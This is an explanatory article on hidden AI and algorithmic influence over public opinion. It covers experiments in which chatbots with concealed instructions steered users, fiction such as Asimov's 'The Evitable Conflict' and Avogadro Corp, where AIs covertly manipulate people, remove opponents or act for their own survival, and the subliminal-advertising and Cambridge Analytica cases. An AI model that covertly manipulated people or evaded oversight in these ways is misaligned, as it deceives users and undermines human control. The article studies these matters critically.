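# Undetected AI influence on public opinion and society, in fiction and in evidence

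## What it means for influence to go undetected

Influence goes undetected when it changes what people believe or do without their noticing its source, its aim or its effect on them. People worried about this long before computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) traces the idea of manipulative politics to ancient Greece, and notes that in 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". The entry also discusses subliminal advertising, which flashes messages too fast for anyone to see, and says that popular accounts of its power are almost certainly wild exaggerations.

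Two kinds of computer system now shape much of what people read and watch. One is the language model, an AI system that produces text, such as the one behind a chatbot. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word. It then writes by repeating that prediction, adding each result to the text so far. Further training, much of it on people's ratings of its answers, pushes it towards replies that people like. The company that runs a chatbot can also begin every conversation with instructions that users normally do not see.

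A ranking algorithm is a program that selects which posts, videos or search results a person sees first. It gives each item a score, often an estimate of how likely that person is to click or keep watching, and puts the highest scores at the top. The algorithm doesn't create the content, so any influence it has comes from which items it shows and in what order. The person doesn't see the scores or the items that ranked too low to appear.

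### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence covers anything that changes a belief or an action, whether or not anyone meant it to. Bad weather, for example, influences how many people vote. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines persuasion more narrowly, as giving people reasons that they can weigh for themselves. It contrasts persuasion with coercion, which removes every sensible option but one. In both cases, the target usually knows what is going on. The paper defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone deliberately exploits a weakness in how another person decides, and that person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

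This view does not easily account for manipulation that people notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though all three are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment, but that does not seem right for a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. A somewhat looser definition fits better, in which manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or by bypassing a person's judgement. Nagging is still a borderline case under this definition, but people can recognise it without an experiment.

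Researchers do not all define persuasion and manipulation the same way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for every attempt to change a belief or behaviour, and "manipulation" for persuasion that subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. So a finding that a chatbot is "persuasive" may mean that it argues well, flatters well, or both.

Intention is harder to establish when the influence comes from a machine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates four questions: whether a system has an incentive to change people, whether it has intent, how covert it is, and whether it does harm. A ranking algorithm built to hold attention could have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged, even if no engineer ever wanted that. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes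 definitions for the European Union's law on AI, relays an account in which a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This doesn't require a human-like mind. The same paper treats covertness as a matter of degree and warns against relying on it alone. For example, most people don't know how a spelling checker chooses its corrections, but it isn't manipulating them.

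The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that deliberate steering is not excused by the fact that some influence is unavoidable. Passengers in a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door is still at fault. The example answers a standard defence of people who design choices, which is that something has to come first in a ranking or on a shop shelf, so no one should object when someone chooses what. Unavoidable influence and deliberate steering can look identical from the outside, which is part of what makes the subject hard to study.

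### Source, aim and effect

People can miss three different things.

| Term | What people miss | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden source | That a machine produced or selected what they see | A program writes a glowing hotel review under a guest's name |
| Hidden aim | What the machine they are dealing with has been set to achieve | A shop's chatbot steers customers to the brand with the best margin |
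| Unnoticed effect | That their own view or choice has changed | A listener grows fond of a song the app keeps playing, and thinks they always liked it |

Concealing the source of a message is different from influencing people without their noticing, and either can happen without the other. A labelled advertisement discloses its source and aim, yet a shopper may choose the brand a week later and believe the price decided it. An influence operation (an organised campaign that conceals who is behind it in order to shift opinion or behaviour) may run a thousand automated accounts that nobody recognises as such, but it has no effect if only those accounts read the posts. The number of fake accounts therefore shows the scale of the deception but not how much it influenced people.

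An AI's aim can be hidden even when people know they are talking to an AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. All of them knew it was an AI, but they did not know that its instructions told it to push them towards a harmful view. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how true that view seemed, people who simply chatted moved 15.3 points towards it. Those whose interface also labelled the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation moved 3.3 points.

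The 12-point gap is good evidence that exposing the chatbot's aim matters, but everyone met the manipulative chatbot, so the study doesn't show how far an honest one would have moved people. People who had just read a warning about manipulation may also have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had moved them. The labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than they reduced people's plans to act on its advice, so someone can notice the manipulation and still go along with it.

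### Why people's own reports cannot settle the matter

Psychologists have distrusted people's own accounts of what influenced them since Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people may be unaware of the thing that influenced them, of their response to it, or of the link between the two.

In their best-known demonstration, passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when the interviewers raised it. In another study, students memorised pairs of words, among them "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Across eight such tests, the memorised pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers (Tide, in this case) from 10% to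 20%. The students remembered the pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and then moved towards what they had written. When asked to recall what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one.

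People over-report influence as well as under-report it, so researchers can't simply adjust their reports upward. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had made the scene more powerful. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who are asked for a cause give a plausible one. Their reports are accurate when the true cause is both conspicuous and plausible, and wrong when it is neither.

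This pessimism has critics. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed on nine listed features, and then to say how much weight they had given each feature. For homes, the stated weights closely matched the weights implied by the choices, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies (1 would be perfect). The match was weaker for films, at 0.57. People also estimated their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests real insight rather than good guessing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that those who cite the stockings study against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

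Both objections count against the claim that people are strangers to themselves, but they offer less support for self-report as a test for hidden influence. The renters were asked about features they had been shown and had weighed. An instruction the user never sees, or a search result that never appeared, is more like the stockings study, where shoppers did not mention the position of the stockings as a reason for their choice.

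Silence is also ambiguous because people may detect an influence without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes a study in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs by sleight of hand before they explained it. People reported the swap in only 13% of those trials, but the paper's evidence, including measurements of pupil size, suggests that they also detected some swaps without saying so. A detection rate is the share of people in a study who correctly report that something was steering them, or how. It depends a good deal on the question asked. "Did you notice anything unusual?" and "Was the assistant biased, and in which direction?" will identify different sets of people.

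### How an experiment finds an effect that nobody reports

A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to receive an influence or not, so that researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to that influence. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town each use a writing assistant to write to their council about a proposed tram line. A coin toss decides which version of the assistant each resident gets. Afterwards, they rate their support for the line from 0 to 100 and say whether the assistant changed their mind.

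| Group | Assistant's suggestions | Average support | People who say it changed their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (500 people) | Favour the tram | 56 | 0 |
| B (500 people) | Neutral | 51 | 0 |

The coin toss assigned residents to the groups at random, so both had roughly equal numbers of commuters, cyclists and people who hate roadworks. With groups of this size, chance differences mostly even out, and the assistant caused the remaining five-point difference. No resident could have discovered this effect alone, since a woman in group A who answers 60 cannot know whether she would have answered 55 with the version she never used.

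The method relies on people to say what they think, but not why they think it. This is reasonable. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that even Nisbett and Wilson trusted people much more to report the contents of their minds than the causes. If the question had been a yes or no, with 52% of group A and 47% of group B in favour, the effect would be five percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. An average shift of five points also doesn't show who moved, since everyone could have shifted slightly or one person in ten could have shifted by fifty.

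Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, ran a real experiment of this form. They had 123 university students write a career plan for a fictional graduate, a man in some versions and a woman in others. The students were randomly assigned to work without AI, with a neutral language model, or with a model whose hidden instructions told it to suggest stereotypically male or female jobs. The recommended job matched the stereotype in 45.0% of plans written without AI, 39.0% of those written with the neutral model and 71.4% of those written with the biased one. None of the 42 students in the biased group reported noticing anything unusual.

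These students knew that the assistant had shaped their essays, but they missed its slant. On a five-point scale, they rated its influence on their career recommendation at 3.50 on average, slightly below the neutral group's 3.71. The experiment measured what they wrote in one sitting about someone else's imaginary career, so it leaves open whether their own beliefs about men's and women's work changed. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found a similar split in writers' accounts of using an opinionated assistant. They felt in charge of their text while its suggestions narrowed which ideas got into it. Two said they read the suggestions in full at first but later accepted them without finishing the sentence.

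Outsiders can seldom run randomized experiments on a company's deployed system, but they can audit it, which means systematically testing what it shows or says to its users. An audit might establish that a search engine puts one party's pages on top, but it cannot establish whether anyone voted differently as a result.

### One person, many people, a whole population

An experiment usually measures the effect on people who certainly met the influence. To get from there to a society takes a second number, the share of the population that meets it outside the laboratory. In the simplest case the two multiply:

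change in the population's average = share of people reached × average effect on each person reached

Suppose a campaign in a city of a million people reaches 10,000 of them and moves each by 20 points on a 100-point scale. Another reaches all million and moves each by 0.2 points. Both raise the city's average by 0.2 points. Someone who has moved 20 points may notice, and their friends may notice sooner. Nobody notices a shift of 0.2 points, and an experiment would need an enormous number of participants to detect it.

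An AI tool's influence on society depends on how many people use it as well as how strongly it affects each user. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the biased assistant raised stereotyped advice by about 26 percentage points compared with no AI. If one student in fifty used such an assistant, and the effect held up outside the laboratory, the share of stereotyped advice among all students would rise by about half a percentage point. A much weaker bias in a tool that nearly everyone uses could have a larger overall effect.

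The multiplication can give a figure that is too high or too low. A campaign may mostly reach people who already agree with it, two campaigns may cancel out, and an effect measured after ten minutes may be gone by the following week. People also talk to one another, so a change in one person's views can spread to others whom the machine never reached. Researchers study this spread with an opinion model, a set of equations for how people revise their views after hearing the views of others.

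## Hidden machine influence in science fiction

By 1950, when the few computers in existence filled whole rooms, science fiction already had machines that secretly steered people. The table compares eight works by who does the steering, through what channel, for what purpose, why nobody notices, and how the story ends.

| Work | Who steers | Channel | Purpose | Why nobody notices | How it comes out |
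|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict", story by Isaac Asimov (1950) | Four computers that direct the world economy | Economic instructions | To protect humanity | The harm looks like ordinary error | An expert infers it |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, novel by Robert Heinlein (1966) | A computer and its human friends | An invented political leader | Independence for the Moon | The leader seems to be a man | The narrator tells the reader |
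| *Metal Gear Solid 2*, video game by Hideo Kojima (2001) | A secret group and its AI | Radio orders, filtered information | To save society from trivia | The orders seem to come from an officer | The AI explains itself |
| *Avogadro Corp*, novel by William Hertling (2011) | An email program | Rewritten emails | Its own survival | The senders are real colleagues | Odd events and paper records |
| *Person of Interest*, television series (2011–2016) | A surveillance AI | Money, records, elections | Order | Each event has an innocent explanation | A few insiders piece it together |
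| "The Perfect Match", story by Ken Liu (2012) | A company's digital assistant | Recommendations | The company's hold on its users | People like what it picks | A neighbour argues the case |
| Opening tale of *Life 3.0*, book by Max Tegmark (2017) | A small team with an AI | Films and news | World power | The AI's work passes for human work | Only the reader learns |
| *Westworld*, third season of the television series (2020) | A forecasting AI and its owner | Jobs, loans, marriages | To prevent humanity's collapse | Rejection looks like bad luck | A rebel sends people their files |

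### The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict"

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) describes a world in which four supercomputers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, tell factories, mines and farms what to produce. War, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines count as robots, so they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. They can't force anyone to follow their instructions, but people do because the results are so good.

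Then small things go wrong. World Steel overproduces, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, a mercury mine in Spain produces too little, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, tours the regions and takes his findings to Susan Calvin, who studies robot psychology.

Byerley has already considered the obvious explanations. The Machines might be faulty, but their head of research says they can't be. He also admits that no human could check, because each Machine is the result of ten rounds in which one computer helped design a more complicated one. Someone might have fed the Machines false data, but they reject any figure that conflicts with the rest of their data, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa. The remaining explanation is that people are disobeying the Machines. Wherever there is trouble, Byerley finds members of the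 Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit the Machines.

Calvin thinks he has cause and effect the wrong way round. When an executive ignores the Machine's advice, the Machine learns how far he tends to stray and adjusts its later advice to compensate. Suppose a manager always makes a tenth less steel than he is told to. To get 90 tonnes, the Machine asks for 100, and he makes 90, believing he has defied it. Disobedience therefore can't explain the losses. In Calvin's view, the Machines have extended the First Law from individuals to humanity as a whole. They have concluded that their own destruction would do humanity the most harm, so they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence.

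The Machines use very little force. Rama Vrasayana loses his iodine plant after the Machine lets a more efficient rival open in the same city without warning him. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, gives up his job after a cave-in that his own calculations seem to have caused. He protests that the Machine gave a different answer the first time, but his superior puts this down to human nature. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen nearly a hundredfold, from roughly 0.001% of output to almost 0.1%, but it is still small enough for the official in charge to dismiss.

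Each regional official also has a local explanation: growing complexity, a labour shortage, Northerners who never consulted the Machine, or the limits of any tool. Only someone who compares all four regions and checks who belongs to the Society can see the pattern, and even Byerley, who does both, misreads it. Everybody knows that the Machines run the economy, but the aim of their influence is hidden.

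Calvin's theory is hard to test. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine to account for the surplus steel, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks it refused to explain because people would be unhappy to learn how little control they have. But her theory could also have explained an answer that blamed a clerical error. She admits that she is guessing, based on a lifetime's experience with robots. She makes one testable prediction, that Byerley will meet obstacles at every turn if he tries to outlaw the Society. The story ends before he tries, and politicians who ban their opponents tend to meet obstacles even without a machine's interference.

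Asimov leaves the reader to decide whether any of this is a disaster, as a rereading in Deseret News (2026) observes. Byerley calls it horrible, and Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful. Calvin argues that humanity never had a say in its future. Climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood always decided it, she says, and the Machines at least understand those forces. This resembles the defence of the shop-shelf designer in the previous section, and the same reply is available. Unlike a drought that ruins a farmer, the Machines single out Villafranca for his politics. Calvin's case is stronger than the designer's, though, because she believes that the alternative is a return to war. Byerley is also an imperfect defender of liberty, since a few minutes earlier he was planning to outlaw a political society and make applicants for important jobs swear that they didn't belong to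 it.

### Machines that work behind a human name

The computer in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* has a harder job than the Machines because nobody has agreed to follow it. In 2075, Earth runs the Moon as a penal colony. The colony's central computer, Mike, has become conscious and joins a revolt mostly for fun and company. According to *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress by Robert A. Heinlein* (Bernardo, 2022), Professor de la Paz, a professional revolutionary, suggests that Mike create a heroic man of mystery. Mike creates Adam Selene, and the movement takes him as its figurehead.

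In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, the colonists know what Adam Selene wants, but not that he is a computer named Mike. Many of them presumably wanted independence before they heard of him, so it's hard to say how much of the revolution is his doing. Heinlein also gives Mike much cruder powers than persuasion. Mike reads the secret files of the Warden, who governs the colony, and disrupts the authorities' work. He strikes the decisive blow against the Warden by switching off the air in his stronghold.

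In *Avogadro Corp*, a program influences people almost entirely through the wording of emails. Hertling's (2014) synopsis of his novel describes ELOPe, which an internet company is developing to make its customers' emails more persuasive. The program needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, and an executive gives the team two weeks to reduce that number or lose all its servers. David Ryan, who leads the project, can't reduce it, so he instructs ELOPe to maximise the project's success by secretly altering any company email that mentions it.

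According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), a review of the novel, the program ELOPe can read all the mail in the system, so it can look up how a person has responded to others and choose its wording to suit. It soon acquires 5,000 servers from other divisions. People who look into the project too closely are locked out of their accounts or sent on pointless journeys. Gene Keyes, an elderly auditor who trusts only paper, is the first to build a case against ELOPe. His distrust of computers had made him look ridiculous, but his paper records are the only ones it can't edit.

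The recipients have no reason to be suspicious, because each message comes from a colleague they know. But concealment may not be necessary. In the novel's pilot test, the messages worked even on project members who knew the program had rewritten them to be more effective. Real people seem better protected than these characters when they are told a machine's goal, as participants were in the chatbot experiment by Smith and colleagues.

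Hertling, like Asimov, gives his characters a reason not to stop the machine. As David and his allies prepare to shut ELOPe down, one of them notices in the news that it has been fostering peace agreements and steadying financial markets. The synopsis ends with the question of whether they should even try to stop it.

The opening tale of *Life 3.0*, an otherwise non-fiction book by the physicist Max Tegmark, applies the same method to the whole world. A secret team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus and keeps it hidden while it earns money, first by doing small online jobs and then by making animated films and series that pass for the work of an ordinary studio. The team then starts news channels, which win trust with good reporting before they begin to favour the team's political programme. Free educational videos also help persuade people, each shifting a viewer's opinion a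 little and making the next video attractive. Many readers would vote for the programme, which includes democracy and cuts to military spending, but Tegmark makes the result uncomfortable by leaving a few unelected people in charge of the planet.

### Machines that decide what people see and get

The player of *Metal Gear Solid 2* controls a soldier named Raiden, who takes orders by radio from a colonel he has never met in person and who turns out to be an AI. Raiden believes he is on a mission to rescue hostages from terrorists. He is told only near the end that the operation was an exercise called S3, supposedly short for Solid Snake Simulation, after the hero of the series. According to Kotaku Australia, the name really stands for Selection for Societal Sanity, and the exercise tests whether its organisers can control human behaviour. By then the player has also been following the colonel's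 orders for hours, an experience that a novel can't easily give a reader.

The organisers are a secret group called the Patriots, who want to control which information survives. According to The Spinoff, they want to filter out trivia so that society doesn't regress. An essay on the game, shalashashka, quotes their AI complaining that people withdraw into a "small gated community" and put out whatever "truth" suits them. The Patriots' answer is to "create context", meaning they decide what stands out from the noise.

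The mess that the AI complains about is the unplanned result of millions of people posting and storing whatever they like, and the conspiracy comes later, as the proposed cure. Kojima has resisted calling the game an AI story. In a WIRED interview relayed by *Hideo Kojima says Metal Gear Solid 2 became the future he hoped*, he describes it as a game about digital society, in which even trivial information no longer fades.

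"The Perfect Match" has no such conspiracy, and nobody mistakes the machine for a person. Sai, an ordinary office worker, uses an assistant called Tilly, made by the company Centillion, to choose his music, food and dates. In the text published by Lightspeed, Tilly knows which women he finds attractive from observing what he looks at late at night in his browser's private mode. She finds him Ellen, who likes the same books and films and laughs at his jokes. The date is a success on every measure, but according to SuperSummary, Sai realises afterwards that he was bored.

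Sai's neighbour Jenny has been warning him for some time. In a passage quoted in The Politic's *Algorithmic Love*, she tells him that he buys what Centillion wants him to buy and dates who it thinks he should date. He replies that everything Tilly suggests has been scientifically proven to fit his taste profile. Both of them could be right. If Tilly has chosen his music for years, she has partly shaped his taste profile, so her suggestions fitting it proves very little. Sai would need to know what he would have liked without her, but he grew up with her. Of the eight works, this is the clearest case of an unnoticed effect.

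Sai and Jenny eventually try to sabotage Centillion, but the company catches them, and its founder defends what it does and tries to recruit them. When an interviewer for Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* asked Liu whether people should embrace or worry about algorithms that decide for them, he began by saying that it depends on one's perspective.

The two television series add machines that influence people's circumstances as well as their opinions. *Person of Interest* follows a small team that uses a back door into an anti-terrorism AI, called the Machine, to save ordinary people from crimes. Its enemy is Samaritan, a second AI with none of the Machine's restraints. In *Untold AI video*, Chris Noessel, a designer who studies how films and series depict technology, credits the series with illustrating social engineering through economic coercion, along with many of the other problems that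 worry AI researchers. In one episode, a pollster reads the voters correctly, but the forecast fails because Samaritan rigged the election. This is fraud rather than persuasion, but it changes who governs without the public knowing.

In the third season of *Westworld*, an AI called Rehoboam predicts the course of each person's life and helps to decide which jobs they get and whom they marry. Caleb, a construction worker, learns that it predicts he will kill himself, and that employers have turned him down for better work because of this. The rejections make the prediction more likely to come true. Caleb could not have found this out himself, since people who are turned down for a job usually assume that somebody else was better. Rehoboam's owner, Engerraund Serac, believes that humanity will destroy itself without such guidance. He turns out to be repeating words that Rehoboam feeds him through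 an earpiece, so he may not be the one in control.

### How common the plot is on screen

In science fiction about AI, only a minority of plots involve machines secretly steering people. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), Noessel's survey of about 120 films, series and single episodes, is the best available source for comparing this plot with the robot uprising. Noessel asked what each story implied people should do about AI and sorted the answers into 35 lessons.

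Sci-fi Interfaces reports that the most frequent lesson is that AI will be a useful servant. The second is that evil people will use AI for evil, and the third is that AI will try to subjugate humanity. AI that wants liberation from servitude ranks sixth, and AI that wants to eliminate humans ranks fourteenth. AI that influences humanity through control of money ranks thirty-first, and is the closest match to Asimov's Machines.

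The lesson that AI will deceive people ranks fourth, but Noessel's category covers more than hidden influence. It includes robots that pass for human, faked media and machines that convince people of their humanity. A robot that passes for human to escape from a laboratory belongs in it, even if she doesn't try to influence public opinion. Noessel has no separate category for machines that quietly change what people think, so stories about them are probably scattered among deception, money, lost privacy and the lesson that AI will diminish people who rely on it too much. The survey therefore doesn't give a percentage for this plot, but it does show that open conflict between humans and machines is a much more familiar story.

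Another reason for caution is that one person did the sorting, which he calls more of a craft than a science. He also gave a long-running series the same weight as a single film. The survey stops in 2018 and leaves out books and games, so of the eight works here it includes only *Person of Interest* and the early seasons of *Westworld*.

Noessel then compared the films with the demands in public manifestos by AI researchers and institutes. Sci-fi Interfaces lists 22 demands that appear on screen and 27 that don't. Preventing AI from economically persuading people is among the 22. The missing ones include several that would help expose hidden influence, such as AI that can explain its reasoning, a right to have a human review its decisions, and measurements that show when its effects are becoming dangerous. Noessel suspects that monitoring makes awkward drama because a writer has to explain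 the AI and then the system that monitors it.

The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* describes a research project that found many AI stories are about control, with AI as a tool that people can't master or that turns against them. Rogue programs like ELOPe fit this pattern well, but Tilly doesn't, because she does what Centillion built her to do and her users are mostly delighted.

### Why the reader has to know

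A story about undetected machine influence normally has to let the reader detect it. If a machine changed everyone's mind and no character, narrator or reader ever found out, readers could not tell the story from one in which people formed their opinions without a machine.

Writers can reveal the hidden machine to the reader at the start or near the end. In *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, Heinlein's narrator chats with "computer boss Mike" on the first page, so the reader knows the secret long before Adam Selene exists, and the interest lies in watching the deception work. Asimov withholds the answer until Calvin explains it. The earlier interviews then read differently, because each official has been describing the steering without recognising it. Kanta Dihal, a researcher on the Cambridge project, remarks that there would be no story if Asimov's Laws of Robotics worked perfectly. A writer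 would have the same difficulty if the machine's influence stayed perfectly secret.

As a result, readers see only hidden influence that someone exposes. ELOPe is discovered because the company happens to employ a man who keeps everything on paper, and the story would be less interesting without him. Readers can't learn from fiction how often real hidden influence would leave evidence, or how often anyone would investigate it.

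Plots also favour large effects and identifiable culprits. A campaign that shifted a whole city's opinions very slightly would be hard to dramatise, because no one would quarrel with a friend over it and there might be nobody to confront at the end. Even Liu, whose subject is the slow shaping of taste, has the company's founder appear and argue his side. The stories would probably share these features whether or not real influence worked that way, so their agreement is no evidence that it does.

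Asimov comes closest to escaping the constraint, because the story ends with Calvin's guess, which the Machines never confirm. Liu leaves a smaller uncertainty of the same sort, since the reader knows exactly what Tilly does but still can't tell which of Sai's preferences are his own.

### Five assumptions the stories share

Together, the eight works make five assumptions about how hidden influence operates. No work makes all five without qualification, and each assumption has at least one exception among the works.

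(a) *The influence on each person is strong.* ELOPe's emails persuade executives to hand over thousands of servers, and Sai lets Tilly choose whom he dates. Rehoboam can determine the course of a person's life. "The Evitable Conflict" is an exception. Calvin says the Machines are shaking the boat "very slightly", and they remove a few opponents through ordinary business failures but leave most people's lives and opinions unchanged.

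(b) *Nobody notices.* The Moon's colonists follow a leader who doesn't exist, Raiden obeys a colonel who isn't there, and Tegmark's audiences admire a studio's work without knowing that a computer does most of it. In "The Perfect Match", however, Jenny notices and says so repeatedly. Sai understands her accusation, but at first he still prefers Tilly.

(c) *The influence reaches almost everyone.* The Machines direct an economy of 3.3 billion people, Rehoboam holds a forecast for nearly everyone, and the Patriots want to filter the information of a whole society. In *Avogadro Corp*, ELOPe at first needs to persuade only the people who allocate servers at one company. Its influence later extends to government policy, so Hertling departs from the assumption for only part of the book.

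(d) *One controller with a purpose is behind it.* Tegmark's team has a political programme, ELOPe has David's instruction, and the Patriots have a plan for civilisation. *Person of Interest* is a partial exception because it has two AIs with opposed aims, but each still has a purpose. None of the eight works is mainly about unintended influence, although the disorder that the Patriots' AI complains about comes close.

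(e) *It comes to light in a single revelation.* Calvin explains everything in one conversation, and the Patriots' AI does so in one long speech. In *Westworld*, the rebel Dolores sends people their own files all at once, and riots follow. In *Avogadro Corp*, an auditor instead uncovers the influence gradually, finding one discrepancy after another. In the *Life 3.0* tale, the public never learns about Prometheus.

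## Warnings of hidden influence in public debate

Two of the best-known real-life scares about hidden influence each began with a man's claims about his own product. In 1957 a market researcher announced that he could sell popcorn by showing people messages too brief to see. In 2016 the head of a political consultancy described how his firm matched advertisements to voters' personalities. Others could at least partly check both claims. More recent warnings mostly concern what future AI systems might do, so readers can only judge the reasoning behind them.

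### Vicary's cinema and Packard's bestseller

On 12 September 1957, James Vicary told a press conference that he had tested a new kind of advertising in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013), Vicary had installed a tachistoscope, a device that can project an image too briefly for viewers to know they have seen it. Every five seconds during the film, it flashed "eat popcorn" or "drink Coca-Cola" for 1/3,000 of a second. Vicary said that after six weeks, sales of Coca-Cola had risen by 18.1% and popcorn by 57.5%. He put the audience at 45,699 people, which the historian Charles Acland suspects was a wild estimate.

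The press believed him. *The Nation* called his technique "the most alarming and outrageous discovery since Mr. Gatling invented his gun". The *Christian Century* advised its readers to buy only from brands that swore not to use it, and a senator warned that teetotallers might find themselves wanting beer. In June 1958 the American television networks banned subliminal advertising.

By then, tests were already failing to support Vicary's claim. Vicary could not repeat his result under controlled conditions. The Canadian broadcaster CBC flashed "phone now" at its viewers, and nobody phoned. In Indianapolis, a television station advertised a food product with subliminal messages for one week and with ordinary, eye-catching commercials for another. Sales rose by 1% in the subliminal week and by 282% in the ordinary one. According to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*,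 Vicary admitted in 1962 that the amount of data he had collected was "too small to be meaningful". Some later accounts say he confessed to inventing the study. *How a Publicity Blitz Created The Myth of Subliminal Advertising* (Rogers, 1992) describes him as an unemployed market researcher at the time, which would have given him a reason to exaggerate.

Subliminal messages may still have some effect. Messaris mentions a few academic experiments in which advertisements worked slightly better with hidden messages than without them, but those experiments didn't compare hidden messages with visible ones. An experiment with a specially made video game compared subtle with obvious product placement, and players remembered the obvious kind better without liking the product any less. Advertisers may therefore lose more than they gain by hiding a message. They would also struggle to hide one in an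 ordinary film, where a single frame lasts 1/24 of a second, long enough for viewers to notice the flash even if they can't read it.

Vance Packard's bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders* came out in April of the same year, more than four months before Vicary's press conference, and contains almost nothing about subliminal advertising. People often connect it with Vicary anyway, and Discover credits it with presenting his ideas to the public. Packard criticised motivation research, in which consultants interviewed consumers at length to uncover wishes the consumers did not recognise. Ernest Dichter, the best-known of these consultants, told Chrysler that American men saw a car as either a wife or a mistress. Packard accused such researchers of trying to "invade the privacy of our minds".

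Packard was less sure that they succeeded, and he never reached a firm answer. He gave most of a chapter to doubts within the industry, including those of a brewery's marketing director who mocked the theory that people buy things because they subconsciously hate their fathers. Packard's critical book made Dichter a celebrity, and Dichter wrote to thank him for all the work it had brought.

Messaris suggests that Dichter's business survived and Vicary's failed partly because Vicary's claim was easier to test. Anyone with a projector and a till could check whether flashed words sold popcorn, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would disprove Dichter's claim about wives and mistresses. Dichter's thank-you letter also shows that critics can help sell a technique by warning that it is dangerously powerful.

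### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, *The Observer* and *The New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of more than 50 million Facebook users without permission. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, said the firm used what it knew about people to "target their inner demons" (South China Morning Post, *Trump election consultants harvested data from 50 million Facebook users*). He later told the Senate that it had set out to exploit neuroticism, paranoia and racial biases (HPPR, *Whistleblower Cambridge Analytica aimed to trigger paranoia and racial biases*, 2018). The firm denied using the Facebook data for Trump's campaign.

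The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spent three years on the case. Its investigators seized or received 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents, and worked backwards from them to the firm's method. The final letter to Parliament from the ICO (2020) describes how it worked:

1. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, made a Facebook app with a personality quiz, and some 300,000 people used it.
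2. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends. By Facebook's estimate, it reached up to 87 million people.
3. Kogan compared quiz answers with the pages people had "liked". He could then use the likes of someone who had never taken the quiz to predict their personality.
4. His company supplied data on about 30 million American voters, which Cambridge Analytica matched by name, date of birth and location to the voter and consumer records it already held.
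5. The firm computed more scores, such as a person's likely party, and grouped similar people together so that campaigns could aim advertisements at them.

A voter who saw one of these advertisements would have known it was an advertisement, but not that someone had chosen it to suit a personality score.

The ICO found little that was special about the firm's methods, which mostly relied on well-known techniques and free, widely available software. The firm appeared to have exaggerated when it advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. Its models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The data Kogan shared with the firm could not have influenced the Brexit referendum because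 it covered American voters.

These findings undermine the firm's boasts, but the regulator, which enforces data protection law, did not set out to measure the firm's effect on votes. It also could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data. A former member of the parliamentary committee that followed the case complained in Byline Times (2020) that the letter was too narrow and left out more recent evidence, such as a Channel 4 News report that Trump's campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting. The complaint is fair, because a campaign can win by keeping its opponent's supporters at home, without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates.

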